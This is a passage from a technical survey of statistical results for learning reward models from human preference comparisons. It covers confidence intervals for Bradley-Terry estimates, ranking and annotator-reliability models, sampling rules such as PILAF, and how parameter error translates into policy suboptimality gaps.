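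3. The slope is zero at $\hat\theta$, and near $\theta^\star$ it changes at the rate $-I$. Therefore $0\approx g_n-I(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$, which gives $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\approx I^{-1}\sqrt n\,g_n$. The covariance of the right-hand side is $I^{-1}I\,I^{-1}=I^{-1}$.

(The argument also requires $\theta^\star$ to lie strictly inside the bound on its norm. If the weights must sum to zero, one inverts $I$ only over the directions that this constraint allows.)

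The simplest case has two responses and one parameter, their reward difference. If the difference is 1, each comparison has information $0.731\times0.269=0.197$. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{197}=0.071$, and a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.14. The table gives the same quantities for other reward differences.

| Reward difference | Win probability | Information per comparison | Standard error, n = 1,000 | 95% interval |
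| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.063 | ±0.12 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.071 | ±0.14 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.149 | ±0.29 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.388 | ±0.76 |

The number of comparisons needed for the normal approximation to be accurate depends on the rewards. If two responses' rewards differ by 5, the worse response wins about 7 times in 1,000. With 100 comparisons, there is a 51% chance that it never wins, in which case the MLE is infinite unless the weights are bounded.

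### Ranking several responses at once

Annotators sometimes rank $K$ responses together. Zhu and colleagues describe this with the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator picks a response as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks from the rest in the same way, and so on. The order of any two responses then follows the Bradley-Terry model. One can maximise the likelihood of the full ranking, or split it into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit those as if they were separate comparisons.

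Theorem 4.3 (2023) gives the limiting distribution of both estimators, with $n$ now counting rankings:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta^\star)\to\mathcal N\big(0,I_K^{-1}\big),\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_{\text{pairs}}-\theta^\star)\to\mathcal N\big(0,A^{-1}BA^{-1}\big).$$

Here $I_K$ is the information in a full ranking, $A$ is the expected curvature of the pairwise log-likelihood, and $B$ is the covariance of its slope. If the pairs were independent, $B$ would equal $A$. But a response that beats one rival in a ranking is likely to beat the others too, so the pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. The full-ranking estimator has the smaller limiting variance because it is the true MLE. (The printed formula for $I_K$ counts every pair twice. At $K=2$ it would give a standard error of 0.050 in the example above instead of 0.071.)

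When all rewards are equal, one can work out both variances by hand. Measured in the norm given by $\Sigma$, now an average over all pairs in each ranking, the expected squared errors are approximately

$$\frac{2}{K-h_K}\cdot\frac dn\;\text{ (full ranking)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8(K+1)}{3K(K-1)}\cdot\frac dn\;\text{ (pairs)},$$

where $h_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. The last column of the table shows how often a 95% interval would contain the true value if its standard error treated the pairs as independent.

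| K | Full ranking, multiple of d/n | Pairs, multiple of d/n | Actual coverage if pairs are treated as independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 87% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 72% |

Splitting the ranking increases the variance by 6% at $K=4$ and 14% at $K=9$. The increase can be larger when rewards differ. If one response is much worse than the others, which are equally good, splitting raises the variance of its estimated reward by 22% at $K=4$ and 53% at $K=9$. The choice of standard error matters more, because fitting the split pairs with ordinary logistic regression software gives confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

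These calculations also show how loose the finite-sample bounds are. Going from $K=2$ to $K=9$ multiplies the squared bound for the full ranking by 410, although the squared error falls by a factor of 12. The bound for split pairs doesn't grow with $K$, but it doesn't reflect the decrease in the error.

Zhu and colleagues simulated both estimators with $K=4$ and $K=9$, between 10 and 500 rankings, and three-dimensional features and weights drawn from normal distributions. Both errors shrank as $n$ grew. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at $K=9$. The comparison is biased toward the full ranking if people don't rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. For example, annotators may order the worst responses carelessly. Splitting rankings into pairs only requires each pair to follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it can remain consistent in some cases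 where the full-ranking likelihood is wrong.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, extend the limit theorem to annotators who differ in how consistently they choose the better response. Let $q$ describe the annotator, for instance by age, education and familiarity with language models. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_0$ is

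$$\sigma\big(s(q)\,[r^\star(x,y_1)-r^\star(x,y_0)]\big),\qquad s(q)=\psi_0(q)+\xi^\top\psi(q),$$

where $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known features of the annotator and $\xi$ holds unknown weights. An annotator with $s=1$ follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with $s=0$ answers at random, and one with negative $s$ tends to prefer the worse response. The term $\psi_0$ has no unknown weight, which fixes the scale. Without it, doubling every $s$ and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. All annotators still share one reward function, so the model covers differences in care or expertise but not differences in values.

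The likelihood is concave in $\theta$ for fixed $\xi$ and in $\xi$ for fixed $\theta$, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between gradient steps on each. If it starts close enough to the true values, the two sets of weights interact only weakly, and the number of steps grows fast enough with $n$, then its output has the same limiting distribution as the MLE. For the reward of a single response, this gives

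$$\sqrt n\,\big[r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)-r^\star(x,y)\big]\to\mathcal N\big(0,\;\phi^\top\tilde I^{-1}\phi\big),\qquad \tilde I=I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\xi}I_{\xi\xi}^{-1}I_{\xi\theta},$$

where $\phi=\phi(x,y)$ and the subscripts mark blocks of the joint information matrix. A 95% confidence interval is $r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)\pm1.96\sqrt{\phi^\top\tilde I^{-1}\phi/n}$, with $\tilde I$ estimated from the data.

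The subtracted term accounts for not knowing the annotators' reliability. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare the same two responses, whose rewards differ by 1. Half of them are known to have $s=1$, and the other half share an unknown $s$. The second half's answers don't help to estimate the reward difference, since any change in it could be offset by a change in their $s$. The standard error is therefore 0.101, compared with 0.071 if all the annotators were known to have $s=1$. If the annotators compared many different pairs, the second half's answers would still help to estimate how large one reward difference is relative to another.

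Liu, Lu and Sun tested the intervals in simulations with three reward weights and two annotator weights. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Comparisons | Coverage for the weights | Coverage for rewards at four points | Average interval length for a weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 95.8% | 91.7% to 94.3% | 2.55 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 92.2% to 92.3% | 1.64 |
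| 600 | 95.2% | 94.9% to 95.3% | 1.26 |

The intervals have close to nominal coverage at 600 comparisons but are somewhat too narrow for rewards at 400. Coverage there falls short by nearly three percentage points, which would rarely happen by chance with 2,000 runs, the number reported for the weights. The intervals are also long, given that no true weight was larger than 0.5.

The PRISM experiment applied the same method to 42,306 comparisons, 80% of them for training, with 2,048 reward features. That is about 17 training comparisons per reward weight, whereas even the smallest simulation had 40 per parameter. Good coverage in the simulations therefore doesn't show that the intervals are reliable for the language-model data.

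Some of the PRISM intervals also look too narrow. For annotators aged 35 to 44, the interval for the reliability coefficient runs from 0.183 to 0.192. Even if every annotator belonged to that age group, the theorem's formula would give an interval this narrow only if typical reward differences were about 4 or more, because $\sigma'$ is at most 1/4. The paper's four example rewards, which are for responses to other prompts, are between −0.1 and 1.4.

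The intervals for comparing two responses are instead too wide. Both estimated rewards use the same $\hat\theta$, so their errors are correlated, and the errors they share cancel in the difference. Liu, Lu and Sun add the two variances, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. The correct variance is $(\phi_1-\phi_0)^\top\tilde I^{-1}(\phi_1-\phi_0)/n$. For features $(3,1)$ and $(3,0)$ and $\tilde I$ equal to the identity, adding the variances makes the interval 4.4 times too wide.

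This could explain an odd result in their comparison of two language models, Zephyr and Dolly. They counted a response as a winner only if the interval for the difference excluded zero, and scored ties as half a win. Zephyr's win rate over 805 prompts was 50.4%, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. Intervals that are too wide would turn most prompts into ties. In one printed example, the estimated difference is 0.02 and the interval runs from −1.14 to 1.18.

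### When the conditions fail

The classical limit requires a fixed number of parameters, invertible information, independent comparisons and a correct model.

If the number of parameters grows with $n$, the MLE can remain biased however large $n$ gets. Suppose each prompt has two responses and its own reward-difference parameter, whose true value is 1, and annotators compare each pair 20 times. The estimated differences average 1.07, excluding the 0.2% of prompts where the better response wins every time. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of this average is about 0.005, so the confidence interval is narrow and excludes the true value of 1.

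The estimates can remain asymptotically normal as the number of parameters grows, if each parameter receives enough data. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) cites results from 2020 and 2023 that prove this for the Bradley-Terry model with a growing number of items and randomly chosen pairs. The network of randomly chosen pairs stays connected only if the number of comparisons per item also grows. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) also considers a growing number of subjects.

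When the information matrix is not invertible, some combinations of weights have no limiting distribution, but others still do. In the earlier example with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing the two responses gives a valid interval for the second weight but none for the first. Similar problems arise when the information grows slowly. In the four-response problem where the plain MLE fails, only one comparison involves the first weight. The usual formula gives that weight's estimate a standard error of 2.3 at every $n$, and the estimate is far from normal because it depends mainly on a single yes-or-no label.

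The theory can still hold when comparisons are chosen actively. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) proves its guarantees for comparisons selected before their labels are seen, assuming fixed dimensions, a correct model and information that stays bounded away from zero. Problems arise when earlier labels determine which comparisons come next or when to stop. Suppose a developer repeatedly compares two equally good responses, checks the 95% interval after every 100 comparisons, and stops as soon as it excludes zero. The developer will find a false difference within ten checks about 19% of the time.

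A normal limit still holds under adaptive sampling if the accumulated information, suitably rescaled, converges to a fixed matrix. In on-policy training, it is simpler to calculate the interval from the latest batch alone, because the comparisons in that batch are independent given the policy that generated it. However, using only the latest batch discards the earlier data. The confidence sets used by online algorithms such as APO allow adaptive choices at every step, but they are wider. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues say that valid inference under adaptive collection and differing annotators "remains largely open".

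If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the MLE is usually still asymptotically normal, but centred on the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones. Its covariance has the sandwich form $A^{-1}BA^{-1}$, as it does for split rankings. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives this covariance for Bradley-Terry rankings of language models. If the model is correct, the variance of a label is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so $B=A$ and the covariance reduces to the inverse information.

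The sandwich covariance corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. In the earlier example, 10% of answers were random, and a true reward difference of 4 appeared as 2.65. With 1,000 comparisons of that pair, the interval is $2.65\pm0.25$, which excludes the true value. The sandwich formula gives the same interval because the wrong model fits all three observed win rates exactly. Sandwich intervals can also perform worse in small samples. In a different choice model, *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) found that intervals based on the information matrix generally had coverage closer to 95% than sandwich intervals.

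A wrong model distorts some parameter estimates more than others. In simulations with non-logistic noise, *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) reports more bias in the Bradley-Terry MLE than in an estimator that does not assume a noise distribution, but the coefficients on covariates remained unbiased. Reward weights resemble these coefficients, but the example with random answers shows that a wrong model can still distort them.

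Another approach is to choose a target that makes sense even if the model is wrong. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores as the least-squares fit to the log odds of all pairs, with every pair weighted equally. Unlike the limit of the MLE, this target doesn't depend on which pairs annotators compare most often.

Neural networks violate the conditions in a more basic way, because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged and the data therefore cannot identify individual weights. *PILAF* proves a normal limit for a general parametric reward under regularity conditions, but such a limit requires an invertible information matrix, which a network with redundant weights does not have. Developers who freeze the features can still use the linear theory for the last layer. But if they trained those features on the same comparisons, the confidence intervals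 omit the uncertainty in the features.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the average difference in score between two language models over a set of prompts, such as medical questions, instead of the reward weights. They fit the scores with a neural network, then correct the estimate with a weighted sum of the network's prediction errors, so that small errors in the scores largely cancel. The weights in this sum come from a random walk between compared models that favours pairs with more Fisher information, which lets indirect comparisons contribute. The corrected average is asymptotically normal with the smallest possible variance, provided the network learns the scores fast enough. This gives confidence intervals for averages over prompts, but not for the reward of a single response.

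For single responses, developers mostly use approximations without a coverage guarantee, such as the spread of predictions across an ensemble of trained networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several such methods by using their uncertainty to choose comparisons. Choosing comparisons with ensembles or with the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, led to better preference learning than choosing them at random. Dropout, which measures how predictions change when parts of the network are switched off at random, did not improve on random selection. These results show which methods can find informative comparisons, but a method can rank comparisons correctly by uncertainty and still give intervals of the wrong width.

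## From the distribution of the parameters to the suboptimality gap

When the error in a reward parameter shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the trained policy's suboptimality gap can shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, like $1/n$, or exponentially. The rate depends on how much the policy changes when the estimate changes slightly. All three rates appear in a problem with only two responses.

### One estimate, three rates

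Suppose the first response's reward exceeds the second's by $\Delta>0$, and annotators compare the two $n=1{,}000$ times. For large $n$, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\Delta$ is approximately normal with mean $\Delta$ and variance $1/(n\sigma'(\Delta))$. Its standard error is 0.071 at $\Delta=1$ and 0.063 when $\Delta$ is close to zero.

The greedy policy picks the wrong response only if $\hat\Delta$ is negative, and it then loses $\Delta$. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, its expected suboptimality gap is

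$$\Delta\;\Phi\big(-\Delta\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(\Delta)}\big).$$

At $\Delta=1$, the estimate would have to be off by 14 standard errors to have the wrong sign, and the expected gap is about $6\times10^{-45}$. For any fixed $\Delta$ the gap falls exponentially with $n$, as it does for RL-LOW.

The expected gap is largest when $\Delta$ is about three quarters of a standard error, or $1.5/\sqrt n$, because a larger $\Delta$ makes a mistake less likely and a smaller one makes it less harmful. At $n=1{,}000$ this $\Delta$ is 0.048, the policy is wrong 23% of the time, and the expected gap is 0.011. Both this $\Delta$ and the expected gap shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and Theorem 3.10 uses the same effect for its lower bound.

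Now add a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often. The learned policy gives the first response probability $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$, which is simply the share of comparisons it won. The regularised gap is therefore the KL divergence between the observed and the true win rates. For small errors this is about

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma'(\Delta)\,(\hat\Delta-\Delta)^2 .$$

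The mean squared error is $1/(n\sigma'(\Delta))$. Its factor of $\sigma'(\Delta)$ cancels the one in the regularised gap, so the mean gap is $1/(2n)$, or 0.0005, for every $\Delta$.

| Expected gap | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 | n = 16,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, Δ = 1 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ | below 10⁻⁶⁸⁰ |
| Greedy, Δ = 0.05 | 0.0107 | 0.0029 | 0.00004 |
| Greedy, worst Δ at each n | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 |
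| KL penalty, β = 1, any Δ (regularised gap) | 0.0005 | 0.00013 | 0.00003 |

The last row reports a different loss from the others. At $\Delta=0.05$, the policy trained with the KL penalty has a suboptimality gap of 0.024, which more data won't reduce. This is more than twice the gap of the greedy policy.

Averaging over prompts can give the greedy policy a $1/n$ rate too. Suppose there are many prompts with two responses each, their reward differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each prompt has its own $n$ comparisons. The policy has a substantial chance of picking the worse response only on prompts with a difference of order $1/\sqrt n$. These prompts make up a share of order $1/\sqrt n$, and each mistake lowers the reward by about $1/\sqrt n$. The average suboptimality gap is therefore about $1/n$, or 0.001 for 1,000 comparisons per prompt.

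### The limiting law of the regularised gap

With $d$ parameters, the regularised gap is still approximately quadratic in the error. For small errors it is $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance of the reward error under $\pi^\star_\beta$, as the earlier calculation for KL penalties showed. With linear rewards, the error for a response is $(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\phi(x,y)$, so

$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top S\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star),\qquad S=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^\star_\beta}\,\phi(x,y)\big].$$

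The matrix $S$ shows which directions affect the value of the policy, while the Fisher information $I$ shows which directions the comparisons inform. Since $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$ tends to $\mathcal N(0,I^{-1})$,

$$n\,\big[V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]\;\to\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{k=1}^d w_k\,Z_k^2,$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables and the weights $w_k$ are the eigenvalues of $I^{-1}S$. Each $Z_k^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and mean 1, so the mean regularised gap is about $\mathrm{tr}(I^{-1}S)/(2\beta n)$.

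In the two-response problem with $\beta=1$, the single weight is 1, so the regularised gap is below $1.92/n$ about 95% of the time, or 0.0019 at $n=1{,}000$. For other values of $\beta$, the weight is $\sigma'(\Delta/\beta)/\sigma'(\Delta)$. This is at most 1 when $\beta\le1$, because a small penalty makes the policy's choice at least as lopsided as the annotators'. With $\Delta=5$ and $\beta=5$, the weight is 30. The policy still gives the worse response a probability of 27%, so its value depends on a reward difference that the labels measure poorly.

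Coverage also enters through the weights. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, each with its own pair of equally good responses and its own parameter. With $\beta=1$ and the comparisons split evenly, both weights are 1 and the mean gap at $n=1{,}000$ is 0.001. If 99% of the comparisons concern the first kind of prompt, the weights are 0.5 and 50, and the mean gap rises to 0.025. (The second kind then has only ten comparisons, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.)

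### Choosing responses to match the policy's value

If the value is very sensitive to some direction, the comparisons should be especially informative about it. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a sampling rule that makes $I$ proportional to $S$, at least in theory. With $r_\pi$ for DPO's implicit reward of the current policy $\pi$, it defines two tilted versions of that policy:

$$\pi^+\propto\pi\,e^{r_\pi},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi\,e^{-r_\pi}.$$

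For half of the pairs, the practical version draws both responses from $\pi$. For the other half, it draws one from $\pi^+$, which moves further from the reference policy, and one from $\pi^-$, which moves back towards it. A language model can do this one token at a time by combining its own logits with those of the reference model. This takes about 1.5 times as much computation per pair as ordinary sampling, but no extra labels.

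The theoretical version, T-PILAF, chooses between the two kinds of pair with a probability that depends on the prompt. With $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ for the normalising constants of the tilted policies, it uses the tilted pair with probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$. Compared with drawing both responses from $\pi$, this multiplies the frequency of a pair whose implicit rewards differ by $t$ by an amount proportional to

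$$2+e^t+e^{-t}=\frac{1}{\sigma'(t)} .$$

T-PILAF therefore collects more comparisons with a predictable winner, which cancels the factor $\sigma'(t)$ in the Fisher information and leaves $S$. Once the prompts are reweighted, a gradient descent step on the DPO loss also moves the parameters in the direction that increases the regularised value fastest, up to a second-order error.

The cancellation is exact only when the sampling policy is already $\pi^\star_\beta$, so the statistical theorems describe the end of training. Theorem 4.2 bounds the limiting covariance of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$ by $C_1S^{-1}$. Theorem 4.3 shows that the second derivative of the regularised value at the optimum is $-S/\beta$, and concludes that for every $\epsilon>0$,

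$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}P\Big(V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)>C_2\,\frac{d(1+\epsilon)}{n}\Big)\le P\big(\chi^2_d>(1+\epsilon)d\big),$$

where $\chi^2_d$ is a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. In high dimensions such a variable stays close to its mean. With $d=4{,}096$, the probability that it exceeds $d$ by 10% is less than one in 10,000.

The paper's text describes the gap as asymptotically chi-squared whatever the reward model, but the theorem only bounds the gap's tail by that of a scaled chi-squared variable, and the scale depends on the problem. Working through the reweighting gives a $C_1$ equal to the largest value of $1+Z^+Z^-$ over prompts, which can reach 39 when rewards span a range of 5. $C_2$ contains a further factor of $1/(2\beta)$.

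The two-response problem shows when the rule helps. The table gives the number of labels needed at $\beta=1$, relative to always comparing the two different responses.

| Reward difference Δ | Both responses drawn from the policy | T-PILAF | Always two different responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 75 | 3.0 | 1 |

When the policy strongly prefers one response, independent draws usually produce that response twice, and the label carries no information. T-PILAF avoids most of this waste because $\pi^-$ produces the other response more often. It is still not optimal in this problem, although the paper's title claims optimality. Language models seldom produce exactly the same text twice, so in practice the waste comes from near-duplicates and is probably smaller.

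The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on dialogue prompts with $\beta=0.1$ and a reward model in place of human annotators. In iterative DPO, every method started from the same first-round policy. The best-of-N baseline used the implicit reward to choose the best and worst of eight responses, and the hybrid baseline drew one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

| Sampling rule | Reward, iterative DPO | KL divergence, iterative DPO | Regularised value, iterative DPO | Regularised value, online DPO |
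| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both from the policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-N | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

(The printed online value for the hybrid rule is −8.96, which does not match its reward and KL divergence.) PILAF reached the baselines' final rewards in iterative DPO with about 40% less training. It also recovered better from a starting policy that had overfitted to old data. These results are useful in practice, but the experiments compare policies during training, far from the limit in the theorems, and don't test how the gap depends on $n$ or $d$. The labels also came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the experiments don't show how the rule performs with real annotators.

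Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper on f-divergences extends the sampling rule to other penalties. Their sampler draws responses in proportion to the weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/f''(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the earlier table of penalties, then tilts the result up and down as PILAF does. For the KL penalty the weight is $\pi$, which gives the original rule.

Their Theorem 4.3 and Proposition 4.4 have the same form as the results for PILAF, and the constant explicitly includes the factor $1+Z^+Z^-$. The $1/T$ gap they prove for this sampler is therefore asymptotic. (The accompanying text mistakenly gives the probability that the bound fails as the probability that it holds.) Their optimistic algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, has a regret bound of order $\log T$ that holds at finite $T$. In simulations with 25 parameters and ten responses, the new sampler did better than the optimistic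 algorithm, and plain greedy sampling was competitive with both.

### A quadratic bound at finite n

The quadratic approximation can be turned into a non-asymptotic result. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove that under smoothness and coverage assumptions the regularised gap of a DPO policy lies between two multiples of $(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top S(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$. This holds for every parameter in the allowed set, not only near the optimum. They then show that once $n$ exceeds a threshold, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

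$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C_{\mathrm{up}}}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(S\,\Sigma^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average covariance under the sampling design, and $C_{\mathrm{up}}$ depends on $\delta$, $\beta$ and the bounds in the assumptions. The threshold grows linearly with the number of parameters, times constants that measure how hard the problem is. A lower bound of the same form holds for every estimator when one averages over a smooth prior distribution of $\theta^\star$.

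The two bounds that Han and colleagues describe as matching do so only up to constants, which can differ by a large factor. The exact limit contains $I^{-1}$ where their bounds contain $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the constants must depend on the slope of the sigmoid. In the two-response problem with $\beta=1$, the mean gap is $1/(2n)$ and the trace is $\sigma'(\Delta)$. If $\Delta$ can be anything up to 5, the upper constant must be at least 75 and the lower constant at most about 2.

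They also use the trace to choose which pairs to label. A developer generates many responses to each prompt and finds the sampling distribution over pairs that minimises $\mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1})$. Since $S$ depends on the unknown optimal policy, they calculate it for the reference policy instead and prove that this increases the trace by at most a constant factor. The factor grows with the distance between the two policies' parameters. Unlike PILAF, the method selects from existing responses before anyone has labelled a pair.

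In their simulations, designs based on the reference policy did nearly as well as designs based on the true optimum. Drawing pairs in proportion to the reference policy did badly and hardly improved with more data. The simulation with one parameter per response used small reward differences, so every pair had a slope near 1/4 and ignoring the slope did little harm. With larger differences, the trace would give too much weight to comparisons with a predictable winner.

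They compared the design with arbitrary selection on language models. The design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence for GPT-2-large trained on 175 comparisons of film reviews. It also raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on half or 60% of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and neither experiment included PILAF or a design based on the full Fisher information.

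### One factor of 1/γ too many

The limiting distribution also shows where the finite-sample bound on the reward parameters is loose. Since $I$ is at least $\gamma\Sigma$, the limiting mean squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma^2\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(I^{-1}\Sigma)}{n}\;\le\;\frac{d}{\gamma n}.$$

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues (2023) gives a bound of $d/(\gamma^2n)$, up to constants. With $d=4{,}096$, $n=100{,}000$ and a reward range of 5, the square root of this bound is 30, while the square root of the limit is 2.5. The latter would be 0.4 if all the compared responses had equal rewards.

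The lemma has the extra factor because it combines two worst cases. It allows the labels to be as noisy as coin flips, as they are when the rewards are equal, and it assumes that the log-likelihood is as flat as it can be, as it is when the rewards are far apart. These cannot happen in the same comparison, because the variance of a label, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, equals the slope $\sigma'$, which is also the curvature of the negative log-likelihood.

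In the two-response problem, one can remove the curvature factor altogether for a policy trained at $\beta=1$. Let $p$ be the true win rate and $\hat p$ the observed one. The KL divergence is at most the logarithm of one plus $(\hat p-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, and this ratio has mean $1/n$. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E\big[V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\;\le\;\frac1n$$

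for every $n$ and every $\Delta$. This non-asymptotic bound is only twice the limiting value, so large constants are not an unavoidable price of finite-sample guarantees.

With more parameters, a standard argument removes one factor of $1/\gamma$ once there are enough data. If a reward difference changes by $t$, the slope of the sigmoid changes by at most a factor of $e^{|t|}$. So when the estimated differences are all within 1 of the true ones, the log-likelihood is at least $1/e$ times as curved as at $\theta^\star$. The squared error in the norm given by $I$ is then of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, and converting to the norm given by $\Sigma$ multiplies this bound by only one factor of $1/\gamma$. The number of comparisons needed to get the estimates that close is roughly $d$ times the largest value of $u^\top I^{-1}u$ over compared pairs, or about 150 for two responses with rewards 5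 apart.

The 2024 bound for APO, the active learning algorithm of Das and colleagues, already has this better dependence, but it grows linearly in $d$, while the bound for the pessimistic MLE grows as $\sqrt d$. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) also uses slopes at individual reward differences in its error analysis. It gives each item its own weight vector and tracks the vector's error across gradient descent steps.

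### Both kinds of result for the same data

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a finite-sample bound and a limit theorem for an algorithm that chooses both which pair to label and which annotator to ask. As in the model of Liu, Lu and Sun, an annotator's reliability $s$ multiplies the reward difference, but here $s$ is known and can vary with the subject of the prompt. In each round, the algorithm picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the estimated information matrix, then updates $\hat\theta$. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid around the estimate.

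The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative one, because labels that are almost never wrong show which response is better but give little information about how much better it is. For two responses whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, one label from an annotator with reliability $s$ carries information $s^2\sigma'(s\Delta)$ about the difference. At $\Delta=1$ this is 0.20 for $s=1$, 0.44 for $s=2.4$ and 0.17 for $s=5$.

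Their Lemma 1 bounds the parameter error at finite $n$ in the norm given by the average information $\hat I$, computed at $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\hat I}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{C_1}{n}\Big[d\log\Big(e+\frac{C_2n}{d}\Big)+\log\frac2\delta\Big]} .$$

Using the estimated information removes the explicit factor of $1/\gamma$, as in the argument above. But $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unspecified positive constants in the lemma, so it doesn't show how the bound depends on the reward range.

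By Theorem 2, the design converges to a fixed one even though earlier labels determine later queries, and $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$ tends to a normal distribution with covariance $I_\star^{-1}$. Here $I_\star$ is the information matrix with the largest determinant that any mixture of the available pairs and annotators can achieve. Actively choosing only the pairs or only the annotators cannot give a larger determinant. The theorem assumes that $I_\star$ is invertible and that the reliabilities are known.

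Theorem 3 bounds the suboptimality gap of a pessimistic policy by twice the right-hand side of Lemma 1, multiplied by a coverage term, $\|I_\star^{-1/2}\phi_{\pi^\star}\|_2$. The bound shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, up to a logarithm. It replaces the information collected with its limit $I_\star$, so it holds only above a threshold sample size that the theorem doesn't give. It also sets the reference vector $v$ to zero, which can make the coverage term larger than necessary.

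The case for pessimism is weaker here than for a fixed dataset. When $I_\star$ is invertible, as the theorems assume, active selection already provides the all-policy coverage that the plain MLE needs. The length of $\hat\theta-\theta^\star$ then goes to zero, and so does the greedy policy's gap, which is at most $2L$ times that length. The paper nevertheless motivates pessimism with a simulation in which the greedy policy's gap stays constant while the parameter error falls.

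The two results give confidence intervals of different widths for a single reward difference. With $C_1=C_2=1$, the interval from Lemma 1 is 3.6 times as wide as the normal one for $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, and 59 times as wide for $d=4{,}096$ and $n=100{,}000$. Most of the extra width comes from covering every direction at once. Even with an exact normal distribution, simultaneous 95% intervals would be 2.2 and 33 times as wide as the interval for a single difference. Pessimism requires simultaneous coverage because the data determine which policy it evaluates, but a comparison of two responses chosen in advance does not.

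### Why neither kind of result replaces the other

The table compares the finite-sample results for the pessimistic MLE and KL-trained policies with the limiting distributions.

| | Finite-sample bounds | Limiting distributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | 1/√n for the worst-case suboptimality gap, 1/n for the regularised gap | Exponential for a greedy policy without ties, 1/n for the regularised gap |
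| Constants | Often unspecified or loose | Exact |
| Curvature | Usually the smallest slope γ, sometimes squared | The slope at each compared pair |
| Dimension | May grow with n, but the bound is uninformative unless n is much larger than d | Fixed while n grows |
| Coverage | Can be limited to one policy, even if Σ is not invertible | Information needed in every direction that affects the gap |
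| Validity | At a stated n, for every problem in a class | As n grows, for one fixed problem |

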